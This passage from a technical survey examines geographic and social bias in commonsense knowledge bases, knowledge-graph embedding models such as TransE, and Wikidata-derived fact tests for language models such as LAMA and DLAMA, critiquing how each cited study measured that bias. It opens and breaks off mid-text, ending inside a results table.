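Mehrabi and colleagues call the negative score prejudice and the positive one favouritism. A nationality with 200 statements, 10 of them negative and 6 positive, would score 5 for prejudice and 3 for favouritism. Disparity is the variance of a quantity across all the targets:

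*D*ᴿ = mean of (*n*(*t*) − average *n*)²

*D*ᴼ = mean of (*O*(*t*) − average *O*)², calculated separately for *O*⁻ and *O*⁺

The representation disparity, *D*ᴿ, has no outside baseline, unlike the representation ratio, so it would reach its ideal value of zero only if Laos and India had the same number of statements.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with positive or negative sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
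| Statements with positive or negative regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Variance in number of statements per target | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Variance in negative-regard scores | 8.74 | 238 |

The square roots of the variances give standard deviations of about 376 statements per target in ConceptNet and 488 in GenericsKB. The averages were about 310 and 90, so coverage was much more uneven in GenericsKB, where one target had around 6,000 sentences.

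The eightfold gap in sentiment has at least two causes other than bias. GenericsKB contains full sentences, which have more room for emotional words than ConceptNet's triples. Most of ConceptNet comes from a dictionary, and dictionary links are usually neutral. Some targets in GenericsKB had 100 per cent negative regard, but percentages based on only a few sentences can easily be extreme, and a target with a single sentence can score only 0 or 100.

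### What the classifiers counted

Mehrabi and colleagues checked the classifiers against human labels of prejudice, favouritism or neutral. Precision is the share of flagged statements that people judged prejudiced, and recall is the share of statements people judged prejudiced that the classifier flagged.

| Detecting prejudice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Regard, ConceptNet | 0.34 | 0.70 |
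| Sentiment, ConceptNet | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Regard, GenericsKB | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, GenericsKB | 0.54 | 0.43 |

People agreed with the regard classifier on only one in three of the ConceptNet triples it labelled prejudiced. Dividing recall by precision shows that it flagged about twice as many triples as people did, while the sentiment classifier flagged about half as many. The two overall rates for ConceptNet, 4.5 and 3.4 per cent, are close, but the classifiers often flagged different triples. The people also disagreed with one another, with agreement of 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

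Some of the errors come from the data. Mehrabi and colleagues single out "british" as an origin with extreme positive and negative scores. The ConceptNet phrases behind its negative scores include "actual bodily harm", "accident and emergency", "barking mad", "bedevilled" and "backpedalling". These are British expressions and spellings, not claims about British people. They were probably counted because dictionary labels mark them as British usage. Other nationalities with dialect labels, such as Scottish and Australian, probably have the same problem.

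The classifiers also measure tone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stereotype. A sentence about a famine in Ethiopia is negative and may be true. A claim that all French people eat croissants for breakfast is false but neutral, so the classifiers would not flag it. The 4.5 and 3.4 per cent are therefore rates of emotionally loaded statements about social groups, about half of them unrelated to geography, and do not measure the share of ConceptNet that consists of regional stereotypes. The individual examples are still strong evidence that such stereotypes exist in both collections.

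### COMeT and a story generator

COMeT predicts missing commonsense facts by generating an object for a given subject and relation. Its developers built it by further training GPT, an early language model already trained on ordinary text, on ConceptNet triples. Mehrabi and colleagues requested ten answers for each pairing of a target with one of 34 relations, which produced about 112,000 statements, including (mexican, Causes, poverty).

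The negative-regard score averaged about 25 per cent for religious targets, and some targets in other categories had sentiment scores as high as 50 per cent. These results are partly due to the method, which paired every target with every relation. The relation "Causes" makes sense for rain but hardly for a nationality. A knowledge base can leave that slot empty, but COMeT had to fill it ten times. It also generated as many statements for thinly covered nationalities as for well-covered ones, so more of its statements about the thinly covered ones were guesswork.

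The other model, which writes short stories, is GPT-2, a later language model, with further training on ConceptNet and ATOMIC, a collection of everyday causes and effects. Mehrabi and colleagues filled 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about traveling to XYZ", with names of places and groups, and collected about 12,000 sentences. A prompt about Germany led to a story about how skilled its people are. A prompt about whether Ukraine is a good place to live led to one about people complaining. For some religious targets, up to 60 per cent of the output was negative.

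Neither experiment shows that ConceptNet caused the stereotypes, because GPT and GPT-2 were trained on a great deal of text before they were trained on any triples. The experiments did not run the same prompts on versions of the models without the commonsense training.

### Removing the flagged triples

Mehrabi and colleagues came closest to a causal test. They deleted every ConceptNet triple that a classifier had labelled positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. Three workers then rated each of about 1,000 statements from the original model and another 1,000 from the retrained one, judging whether the statement was neutral towards the group and whether it was valid common sense ("quality" in the paper).

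| Targets | Neutral, original (%) | Neutral, filtered (%) | Quality, original (%) | Quality, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 30.1 |
| Religion | 43.5 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Gender | 56.4 | 58.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| Profession | 57.0 | 62.2 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| All | 55.8 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 49.9 |

After filtering, neutrality rose by 4.7 points and quality fell by 5.9. Statements about professions were as good as before, but the valid share for countries and nationalities, which already had the lowest quality, fell from 41 to 30 per cent. This drop is most likely because the filter deleted true statements along with prejudiced ones, as the regard classifier's low precision suggests.

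The classifier scores barely improved. The share of output with neutral sentiment rose from 62.6 to 63.2 per cent, and the share with neutral regard from 78.2 to 78.6. If the flagged triples had been the main source of COMeT's loaded statements, removing them should have had a larger effect. Either many prejudiced triples escaped the filter, which is plausible given the sentiment classifier's low recall, or COMeT had learned much of its prejudice from the text it was trained on before ConceptNet. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that deleting emotional statements about places has significant drawbacks as a way to remove stereotypes about them.

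### Knowledge that holds in one place

A different approach is to record where a statement holds. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "geo-diverse commonsense" for knowledge that people in one region share but that may not apply in another. For example, American brides usually wear white, while brides at traditional Chinese and Indian weddings usually wear red.

GeoMLAMA has 3,125 fill-in-the-blank prompts on 16 topics for the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. To keep stereotypes out, the researchers chose topics that exist everywhere but vary between countries, such as staple foods, and had people familiar with each country supply the answers. They then surveyed 33 people about their own countries and kept the answers that a majority supported. This survey is the most direct check in any of these projects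 of whether an answer reflects custom or stereotype, but it was small, with only about seven people per country.

A model chooses each answer from a list. Yin and colleagues score an answer by the average log probability that the model gives to its tokens, then subtract the score for the same prompt with no country named. Without the subtraction, a model might choose "knives" for China because the word is more common than "chopsticks". The 11 multilingual models, all from 2022 or earlier, mostly got 30 to 40 per cent right and beat random guessing by 2 to 15 per cent, though one did worse than guessing on Persian prompts.

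The models did not favour American answers. A country's own language was not always the best one for asking about it. For example, English was not the best language for questions about the United States. Yin and colleagues suggest reporting bias as a possible explanation. People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so outsiders may describe a custom more often than the people who practise it.

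### Collections that label statements by culture

Larger collections either separate customs from stereotypes automatically or do not separate them. Deshpande and colleagues built StereoKG by searching Reddit and Twitter for questions such as "Why are Germans..." and statements such as "Americans are so...", which they turned into 4,722 entries on five nationalities and five religious groups. They treat "cultural knowledge" and "stereotype" as interchangeable because, they argue, even experts struggle to tell them apart.

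The phrasing of the search affects what it finds, since people who ask why a nationality is a certain way have already assumed that it is. The classifier rated 49.3 per cent of the entries on the French as negative, compared with 21.0 per cent of those on Germans. StereoKG is a reasonable record of what English-speaking users of two websites say about foreigners, but it is a poor source of facts about the people they describe. It may still help software recognise hate speech, but the test sets had only 9 and 33 relevant examples.

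CANDLE searches a cleaned web crawl for general statements about 386 countries, regions, religions and occupations. With some exceptions, it keeps only those about food, drink, clothing, rituals, traditions or, for occupations, behaviour. A claim that people of a certain nationality are lazy fits none of the categories for places. In samples covering five countries, 1 per cent of CANDLE's statements were judged offensive by at least one rater, compared with 18 per cent of StereoKG's.

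CANDLE also ranks statements partly by distinctiveness. The software divides the number of sentences on a topic, such as food, by the number that make a similar claim about any country. If 2,000 of 10,000 sentences say that some country's food is good, that claim scores 5, while a claim found in only 50 sentences scores 200, before the software takes logarithms and rescales. This removes platitudes, but it also favours whatever makes a country look unusual. Nguyen and colleagues' five examples of Chinese clothing concern weddings, funerals, New Year, opera and ancient emperors. GPT-3, which they used for comparison, produced sentences about jeans, T-shirts and winter coats. The CANDLE statements are true and more informative, but they are chosen so narrowly that a reader who had only those would not learn what people in China wear to work.

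MANGO, the successor to CANDLE, takes its statements from GPT-3.5 instead of web pages. Each entry has a concept, a culture and a statement, such as (tipping; Japan; Not a common practice). MANGO has 167,000 statements about 11,000 cultures, including 9,097 about the United States, about twice as many as about Japan. The software discards entries whose culture name includes words such as "some", "many" or "parts of" because these are too vague, so it drops a statement about parts of India but keeps one about India as a whole.

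Raters scored the collections from 0 to 2 on how well they avoid stereotypes. StereoKG got 0.85, CANDLE 1.54 and MANGO 1.61. The order is plausible, but agreement among raters was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Most workers on the rating platform live in the United States or India, and about a fifth of the raters said they were unfamiliar with the cultures described. The scores therefore largely measure what outsiders find offensive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MANGO could be used to reinforce stereotypes, and that nobody can trace its statements to a source.

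The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (2026) has the same weakness. Tonga and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate chains of actions for China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding. Two native speakers per country judged whether each link was correct and whether it was specific to that country. For Egypt, 89.2 per cent of the links written in English were correct, but only 56.9 per cent were specific to the country. In Arabic the figures were 82.8 and 13.4 per cent. Raters can identify false customs this way, but Tonga and colleagues did not test systematically for stereotypes and report only that raters flagged few items in a subset.

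*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately collects and labels stereotypes. Local organisations telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and asked each for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. The dataset contains 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 other languages, with participants' ratings of how offensive and how widespread each one is. Nobody has to decide whether an entry is a stereotype or a custom, because participants supplied it as a stereotype.

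A list of nationalities also misses many of the stereotypes in the collection. More than half of the English entries, 1,919, concern ethnic groups in the four countries, and another 382 concern regions or states. In Ghana, many of the stereotypes about witchcraft target the Ewe. Mehrabi and colleagues' list includes Ghanaian and Nigerian but no ethnic group within either country, so their audit could not have found these stereotypes even if ConceptNet contained them.

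Verma and colleagues then tested six models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one mentioning a group and the other a trait, and counted how often it inferred one from the other without grounds. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 36.2 per cent of the Kenyan stereotypes in English and 38.8 per cent in Swahili. GPT-5.1 did so for 4.5 per cent of the South African ones in English and 4.2 per cent in Zulu. The rate was higher in the African language in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 for Ghana and Nigeria, so a test in English alone would have understated the problem. Verma and colleagues write that the rate is higher in English in many cases, but their figures show this in only the other 7 comparisons.

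## What models learn from uneven triples

COMeT learned from ordinary text before it learned from commonsense triples, so its output about nationalities is weak evidence about the triples themselves. Other models learn only from triples, so their errors about places must come from the knowledge base or the training method.

The usual task for such a model is link prediction, guessing facts that a knowledge base lacks. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, cite an estimate that Freebase had no place of birth for over 70 per cent of its people and no nationality for over 75 per cent.

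### How TransE places a town

Most link-prediction models give each entity and each relation an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treats a relation as a movement from one entity to another. For a true triple, the numbers for the subject (*h*) plus the numbers for the relation (*r*) should land near the numbers for the object (*t*):

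*h* + *r* ≈ *t*

A triple's score is the distance between *h* + *r* and *t*, and a smaller distance means a more plausible triple. Bordes and colleagues used 50 numbers per entity for Freebase, but the example below uses two to show the arithmetic, and its positions are invented.

| Town | Position | Plus "country" (2, 1) | Plus "time zone" (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | (1, 3) | (3, 4), Germany | (0, 5), Central European Time |
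| Lagos | (2, 0) | (4, 1), Nigeria | (1, 2), West Africa Time |
| Ejura | (1, 0) | (3, 1), Ghana | (0, 2), Greenwich Mean Time |

If nobody had recorded Ejura's time zone, the model could still predict it by adding the vector for "time zone" to the town's vector and finding the nearest entity.

Training starts from random positions. The program takes a true triple, makes a false one by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity, and calculates a penalty:

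penalty = max(0, *γ* + distance for the true triple − distance for the false triple)

The margin *γ* was 1 in the Freebase runs. If a false triple already scores worse than the true one by more than the margin, the penalty is zero and the pair doesn't change the embeddings.

### A town with one triple

Suppose the knowledge base's only triple about the town of Ejura is (Ejura, country, Ghana), and training has placed Ejura at (1.8, 0). Adding "country" gives (3.8, 1), which is 0.8 from Ghana and about 3.1 from Germany. If the false triple names Germany, the penalty is zero and Ejura does not move. But the nearest country to (3.8, 1) is Nigeria, 0.2 away, and adding "time zone" to Ejura gives a point closer to West Africa Time than to Greenwich Mean Time. The model therefore predicts the wrong country and time zone for Ejura, and most false triples will not correct these errors.

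A false triple that names Nigeria would move the town's vector, but training rarely produces one. The smaller Freebase extract that Bordes and colleagues used has 14,951 entities, and they trained for at most 1,000 passes. If the program replaces the object half the time, it has about a 3 per cent chance of ever picking Nigeria for a town with one triple. Each further triple about Ejura gives the program another chance to pick a wrong answer that moves the town's vector, and leaves fewer positions where that vector incurs no penalty.

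Random replacement also puts sparse entities at a disadvantage. The extract has 483,142 training triples, so each entity appears as a random replacement about 32 times per pass, however much the knowledge base contains about it. An entity with one true triple would appear as a replacement about 32 times for each time that triple came up. Many of the resulting false triples have no effect, but the rest move the entity's vector in ways unrelated to any fact about it.

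The standard test would not have exposed any of this. Bordes and colleagues hid a triple's subject or object, ranked every entity as a possible answer, and counted how often the right one was in the top ten. TransE ranked it there 47.1 per cent of the time. But the Freebase extract they used contained only entities with at least 100 mentions, fewer than one in 5,000 of the total, so the test included no town like Ejura, and an entity absent from the knowledge base can never be the answer.

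### Accuracy for sparsely described entities

*Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Jin and colleagues, 2023) directly compared well-described and poorly described entities, testing two newer models on a revised version of the Freebase extract. Accuracy depended much more on the entity to be predicted than on the entity in the question, and most of all on how often the right answer already appeared as the object of the same relation.

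A model should be worse at placing a Ghanaian town such as Ejura in the right country if few other entries give Ghana as their country. If DBpedia's country statements are as uneven as its population figures were in 2018, a model trained on it has roughly a hundred French examples for every Yemeni one. Shomer and colleagues improved accuracy on rare pairs of relation and answer by blending existing triples that share an answer into synthetic ones, but this adds no facts about Ghana or Yemen.

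Jiang and Chen (2025), in *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution*, studied how models use text descriptions to place entities that are new to a knowledge base. They trained on 50 samples of a Freebase extract, which varied in how unevenly triples were spread across entities. Accuracy rose strongly with an entity's number of triples. They attribute this to training, where the number of triples affects both the quality of the embeddings and the updates to the model's weights.

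The pattern persists in *Beyond Triplet Plausibility* (2026), which tests a model that predicts which relations an entity ought to have, such as a birthplace. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, generally rises with the number of relations already recorded for an entity, but drops for entities with the most relations, possibly because there are few of them. In the three test collections, the group with the fewest relations scored 0.53, 0.37 and 0.34, and contained 62.7, 82.0 and 94.1 per cent of the entities. Even in this group, entities in the Freebase collection had 9 to 11 relations, while Ejura's infobox yields seven.

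An overall score can hide these effects. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) shows that popular entities are as dominant in the test data as in the training data, and proposes giving less weight to predictions whose answer is a popular entity.

None of these studies breaks accuracy down by country. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) uses a test called MALT, which treats an entity as sparsely described if Wikidata has at most 13 triples about it. MALT covers businesses, musical works and people, and does not break them down by region. In 2023 Wikidata had an average of 13 facts about each Vietnamese person and 21 about each German, so the typical Vietnamese entry was close to MALT's limit. It is reasonable to expect lower accuracy for Vietnam, but the size of the gap is unknown. It probably varies by relation, because a town's country is one of about 200 possible answers, while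 a person's birthplace could be any of a million.

### Rules without counterexamples

Rule mining programs look for patterns that hold across many triples and, unlike embeddings, write them down as rules, such as "a child has the same citizenship as a parent". It is hard to know how far to trust a rule, because a knowledge base rarely records which statements are false.

Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, the predecessor of AMIE+, compare two measures of confidence:

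standard confidence = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

partial-completeness confidence = correct predictions ÷ predictions about subjects with at least one recorded value

Both measures count a prediction as correct if the knowledge base already contains it. The standard measure counts every absent fact as false. The other assumes that if the knowledge base gives any value of a relation for a subject, it gives all of them, so it counts a prediction as false only when the knowledge base records other values but not the predicted one. If no value is recorded, it leaves the prediction out of the score.

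Partial-completeness confidence is a sensible way to avoid penalizing rules for missing data, but it goes wrong when the gaps follow a pattern. In an invented example, a knowledge base lists 40 universities in Ghana but gives a city for only 12, all in Accra, because editors filled in the capital's institutions first. The rule "a university in Ghana is in Accra" has a standard confidence of 12/40, or 0.30. Its partial-completeness confidence, which counts only universities with a listed city, is 12/12, or 1. A program that relied on the second figure would place the other 28 in Accra too, including Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, which is in Kumasi. Entering that one university's city would lower the partial-completeness confidence to 12/13, or 0.92.

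If the 28 universities had no entries at all, both measures would equal 1. A university whose entry lacks a city lowers the standard measure, because the prediction counts as false, but a university with no entry changes neither measure. The same kind of rule would fail immediately for a country with several hundred fully described universities.

AMIE's default settings would usually discard the Accra rule, because they require a rule to account for at least 1 per cent of the facts in the relation it predicts. This filters out false rules learned from small countries, but it also means that most rules are learned from well-covered countries and then applied everywhere. For example, a rule that children share a parent's citizenship would be wrong for many children of Kuwaiti mothers, because citizenship in Kuwait normally passes through the father, and a few Kuwaiti exceptions would hardly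 change the rule's confidence.

Galárraga and colleagues checked predictions against a later version of the same knowledge base and looked up samples of the rest in Wikipedia. This is a fair test for places Wikipedia covers, but for other places there is often nothing to check against.

AMIE+ also had no counterexamples in Janowicz and colleagues' experiment with popes, generals and presidents, but those records were complete. More data would correct the rule about Accra, but there were no missing presidents who could correct the rule that presidents are male. Because the researchers had to add everyone's sex themselves, the experiment shows what rule mining does with all-male data and is not a finding about DBpedia's own contents.

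### Occupations in 21 geographies

Janowicz and colleagues also wrote that uneven coverage distorts embeddings, pushing less typical cases further from the rest, but they did not test this. Das and Soni (2025) came closest to a test by region in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*. They built a separate set of triples for each of 20 countries and for "Arabia", which combines the states of the Arabian Peninsula. Only three of these 21 geographies (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa) are in Africa.

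The method has four steps:

1. For each occupation with at least two men and two women, hide the occupation link for half the people who have it, keeping the ratio of men to women.
2. Train embeddings on what is left.
3. Join the embeddings of a person, the relation and an occupation, and train a classifier to decide whether the person has that occupation. The hidden links serve as the true cases, and an equal number of people without the occupation serve as the false ones.
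4. Compare the results for men and women.

Das and Soni repeated this with four embedding methods. TransE adds embeddings, DistMult multiplies them, CompGCN combines each entity's embedding with those of its neighbours, and GeKC estimates how probable a triple is. The true positive rate is the share of real occupation links that the classifier accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of false links it accepted.

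| Method | True positives, men | True positives, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

GeKC, the newest method, made the fewest false guesses and had the widest gap between men and women. CompGCN had no gap on average. The standard deviations for TransE and GeKC were 0.09 or 0.10, as large as the gaps.

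Das and Soni then labelled each occupation in each geography as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. They called an occupation male-biased if the classifier does better for men, even if men don't dominate it. They used a clustering program to group geographies with similar counts of each label, and concluded that the groups separate the Global North from the Global South whichever method they used.

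### North and South, or large and small

The gender clusters look like that at first glance. The table groups the first two clusters from TransE and DistMult as the North, as Das and Soni do.

| Geography | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, UK, US | North | North | North | North |
| Arabia, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey | South | South | South | South |
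| Russia, Spain | North | North | North | South |
| Argentina, Israel | North | North | South | North |
| Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea | North | North | South | South |
| Brazil | South | North | North | South |

Thirteen of the 21 countries stay in the same cluster and eight move. CompGCN groups New Zealand, Israel and South Korea with Nigeria, and Brazil with the United States. When Das and Soni used age instead of gender, DistMult grouped Australia with Nigeria and Mexico with the United States. The clusters differ in average income, but so would any grouping that keeps the seven rich countries together and the six mostly poorer ones together.

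A simpler explanation is that the clusters partly reflect how many occupations Wikidata records for each geography. Das and Soni count each geography's occupations in five categories without dividing by the total. If Germany had 1,183 occupations and Arabia 200, and half were male-biased in both, Germany's count would be about 592 and Arabia's 100. A clustering program that compares the raw counts would separate them, although the proportions are the same.

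This can be checked for 12 of the 21 geographies, because *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, lists how many occupations each has in Wikidata. The numbers run from 527 for Brazil to 1,886 for the United States in CompGCN's northern cluster, and from 200 for Arabia to 430 for India in its southern cluster. These ranges do not overlap, and the number of occupations explains Brazil's place in the northern cluster better than wealth does. It predicts TransE's clusters less well, because TransE puts Argentina (420) in the North and India and Brazil in the South. The counts also come from an earlier extraction with a looser rule for including occupations. So size is probably a cause of part of the split, and dividing each geography's counts by its total would show how much of the split remains.

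The interpretation of individual occupations is weaker still. Das and Soni suggest that intellectual jobs are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and that physical jobs show the reverse. But with TransE, businessperson, photographer and physician appear on both lists. This can happen because a cluster contains several countries with different biases. Some occupations also have very few people. An occupation with two men and two women leaves two hidden links to split between training and testing.

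Das and Soni measured how gender and age gaps vary by region. They averaged their accuracy figures over all 21 geographies, so the results cannot show whether the models predict a Nigerian's occupation less accurately than a German's.

### Whether the data or the training is at fault

Radstok and colleagues argue that the people who choose the data are responsible for making it representative, and that the models are not to blame for bias. They tested this with gender, using small extracts of Wikidata and DBpedia. For each of the five most common occupations, they asked a model for the 100 people most likely to have it and compared the share of women among them with the share in the data. They then added women from the full knowledge bases until the numbers of men and women were closer, and retrained. These are the results for TransE on Wikidata.

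| Occupation | Women in original data (%) | Women predicted (%) | Women in balanced data (%) | Women predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 34.7 | 74.7 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 |

The predictions followed the data, which supports the argument, but they also overshot the data. The average gap between the data and the predictions grew from about 3 percentage points to about 25, and with DistMult it grew from 3 to 16. Radstok and colleagues attribute this to greater variance from the larger number of people. But variance should push the share down about as often as up, and the models predicted more women than the data contained in all ten comparisons on the balanced Wikidata extract. The selection method may be responsible, because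 they chose women who shared the most relations with the original extract, and well-described people may rank higher.

The opposing view is that training makes bias worse. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that embeddings reproduce or amplify the social biases of a knowledge base. Of the papers they reviewed, only Bourli and Pitoura's compared a model's bias with the original frequencies, and it found amplification. They also describe a study by Du and colleagues, which found that adding synthetic triples to balance men and women had inconsistent effects on bias across occupations, and that triples about sparsely described entities were among the main sources of gender bias.

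Das and colleagues also conclude that training alters the bias in the data, but they used different formulas to measure bias in the data and in the embeddings, so some of the change may come from the formulas. Their stronger result is that two methods trained on the same triples produced different biases. For Germany, the 20 most male-biased occupations under TransE had none in common with the 20 under another method, ComplEx.

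Agreement was higher for Arabia, Kenya and South Africa, but most of Kenya's apparent agreement comes from how few Kenyan occupations Wikidata records, so it is weak evidence of a regional difference. The overlap between Kenya's two lists of the top 80 male-biased occupations was 0.70, where 1 means identical lists. But the data had only 100 Kenyan occupations, and two lists of 80 drawn at random from 100 would overlap by about 0.67.

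The evidence fits the idea that the data largely determines the direction of a model's predictions and the training method changes their size, sometimes a great deal. Applying this to geography requires some caution, because none of these studies balanced a knowledge base by country and retrained a model on it. Radstok and colleagues could add women because the full Wikidata had plenty of women footballers missing from the small extract. Doing the same for Ghanaian towns or Yemeni villages would first require finding a source that lists them.

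## Factual tests for language models drawn from Wikidata

Language models learn mainly from running text, so geographic imbalance in Wikidata triples affects them less directly than it affects TransE. But researchers often use these triples to test what language models have learned. If most of the triples concern Western countries, most of the test questions do too, and the overall score mainly reflects the model's accuracy on those countries.

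### From a triple to a missing word

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), and it set the pattern for many later tests. They wrote a template for each relation. The one for "country" is "[X] is located in [Y]", so (Lagos, country, Nigeria) becomes "Lagos is located in ___". The model gives each of about 21,000 words a probability of filling the gap, and its answer is correct if "Nigeria" ranks first. If a question has several right answers, the program removes all but the one being tested before ranking.

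The main part of LAMA has 34,039 triples from 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. Petroni and colleagues kept only triples whose answer is a single token, a unit of text that is often a whole word. This rule allows "Ghana" as an answer but excludes "Burkina Faso".

BERT-large scored 32.3 per cent on LAMA's Wikidata questions, the highest of the models tested. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent. Some questions are also easier because a name hints at the answer. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) gives the example of guessing that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian, and mentions a harder subset of LAMA that other researchers made for this reason.

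### How T-REx selected the facts

LAMA's triples come from T-REx, a 2018 dataset that matches Wikidata triples to sentences in English Wikipedia. *T-REx*, by Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, starts with 4.6 million abstracts (the opening sections of articles) from a DBpedia dataset and 144 million Wikidata triples. The software finds the entities named in each abstract and records a match whenever a Wikidata triple joins two of them.

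Three matching rules were tried. The loosest pairs any two entities in a sentence, another assumes that every sentence is about the subject of the article, and the strictest also requires words for the relation.

| Rule | Matches (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any two entities in a sentence | 11.1 | 88.0 |
| Article's subject and one entity | 5.2 | 97.8 |
| Both entities and the relation | 1.2 | 95.7 |

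The usual description of T-REx, 11 million triples at 97.8 per cent accuracy, combines the size of one version with the accuracy of another.

A sample record on the *T-REx* project page matches the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the article on Andorra. That sentence gives the country's name in Catalan, but the abstract doesn't mention an official language until much later. The triple is true, but the software matched it to that sentence because both names appear there.

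For geography, the triples this method leaves out matter more than the false matches. T-REx can include a triple only if an English article mentions both of its entities in the opening section. DBpedia lacked most of the Yemeni population figures that Wikidata held in 2018, so most of those Yemeni places probably had no English article. If so, T-REx and any test drawn from it could contain almost nothing about them.

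Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, collected facts directly from Wikidata and checked how many were also in T-REx, which matches Wikidata facts to English Wikipedia abstracts. They compared Western facts with those from another region in three sets. T-REx contained 39.9 per cent of the Western facts and 17.9 per cent of the Arab ones in the first, 44.4 per cent of the Western and 22.6 per cent of the Asian in the second, and 32.2 per cent of the Western and 17.7 per cent of the South American in the third. Matching to English abstracts therefore kept Western facts about twice as often as facts from the other regions.

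X-FACTR, a test in 23 languages, also draws on T-REx. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) sampled 1,000 subject-object pairs for each of 46 relations and allowed answers of several words. They were more likely to choose facts that appeared more often in the abstracts. They argue that this weighting brings the test closer to real use, but it also favours facts that English Wikipedia repeats.

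### How Western the questions are

Keleg and Magdy examined 26 relations that involve people or places. They counted a triple as Western if its subject or object belonged to one of 21 countries, of which they list 20: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland and 14 countries in western and southern Europe. Classifying Sweden, Poland and Greece as non-Western lowers the Western share, while counting triples that join a Western entity to a non-Western one as Western raises it.

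| Relation | T-REx (% Western) | X-FACTR (% Western) | LAMA (% Western) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 91.2 | 91.0 | 96.9 |
| Place of birth | 68.2 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| Country | 44.0 | 45.7 | 41.6 |
| Genre | 17.0 | 18.3 | 58.8 |
| Religion | 45.5 | 48.0 | 14.8 |
| All 26 relations | 57.1 | 62.7 | 63.6 |

The listed countries have about 10 per cent of the world's people, so LAMA's representation ratio for them is about 6.

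Keleg and Magdy's figures indicate that LAMA and X-FACTR look more Western than T-REx mainly because they limit each relation to about the same number of questions. T-REx has more than 730,000 "country" triples, most of them non-Western, which lowers its overall Western share. If every relation has equal weight, the average Western share is 62.7 per cent in both T-REx and X-FACTR and 61.9 per cent in LAMA. The limit therefore explains the difference better than the single-token rule, which Keleg and Magdy suggest may have made LAMA more Western than T-REx.

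The single-token rule greatly changed individual relations. It probably explains the low Western share for religion, since it keeps "Islam" and drops "Catholic Church".

### Guessing Islam

Kassner, Dufter and Schütze translated LAMA into 53 languages, and Keleg and Magdy looked at that version's questions about people's religion. Islam was the right answer for 53.7 per cent of the English triples, so a program that always answered "Islam" would have got more than half of them right.

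Multilingual BERT, an early model covering about 100 languages, scored 54.6 per cent on religion in Russian, 30.1 per cent in Korean and 1.5 per cent in English. The English score was so low partly because of the template, "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". The model tended to fill the gap with "Muslim" or "Christian", but the scoring program counted only "Islam" or "Christianity" as correct.

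When Keleg and Magdy merged such pairs, they found that the model often gave the same answer whoever the question was about. Its most common answer was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil. The test therefore cannot show whether a high score in Arabic or Russian reflects knowledge or a default answer that happens to be correct. The same problem affects questions about native languages, because French is the correct answer for 60 per cent of the triples.

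### A test with balanced regions

Keleg and Magdy built their own test, DLAMA, by querying Wikidata directly instead of using T-REx. DLAMA has 78,259 triples in three sets, each of which pairs the Western countries with either 22 Arab countries, 13 countries in East and Southeast Asia, or 12 in South America.

One test drawn from Wikidata covers 20 relations. For each relation, it includes up to 1,000 triples about people or places in a group of countries, selected by the length of the longest Wikipedia article about the subject. Every subject and object must have a name in both languages of the set. Where Wikidata lists several right answers, the test accepts any of them, and it also accepts broader answers, such as "English" for "American English". The model ranks only the answers that occur for that relation, which is easier than choosing from 21,000 words.

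The models below are small and date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

| Model | Language of questions | Other region | Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arab countries* | | | |
| Multilingual BERT | Arabic | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| Arabic BERT | Arabic | 33.6 | 23.0 |
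| Multilingual BERT | English | 21.2 | 37.7 |
| English BERT | English | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| *Asian countries* | | | |
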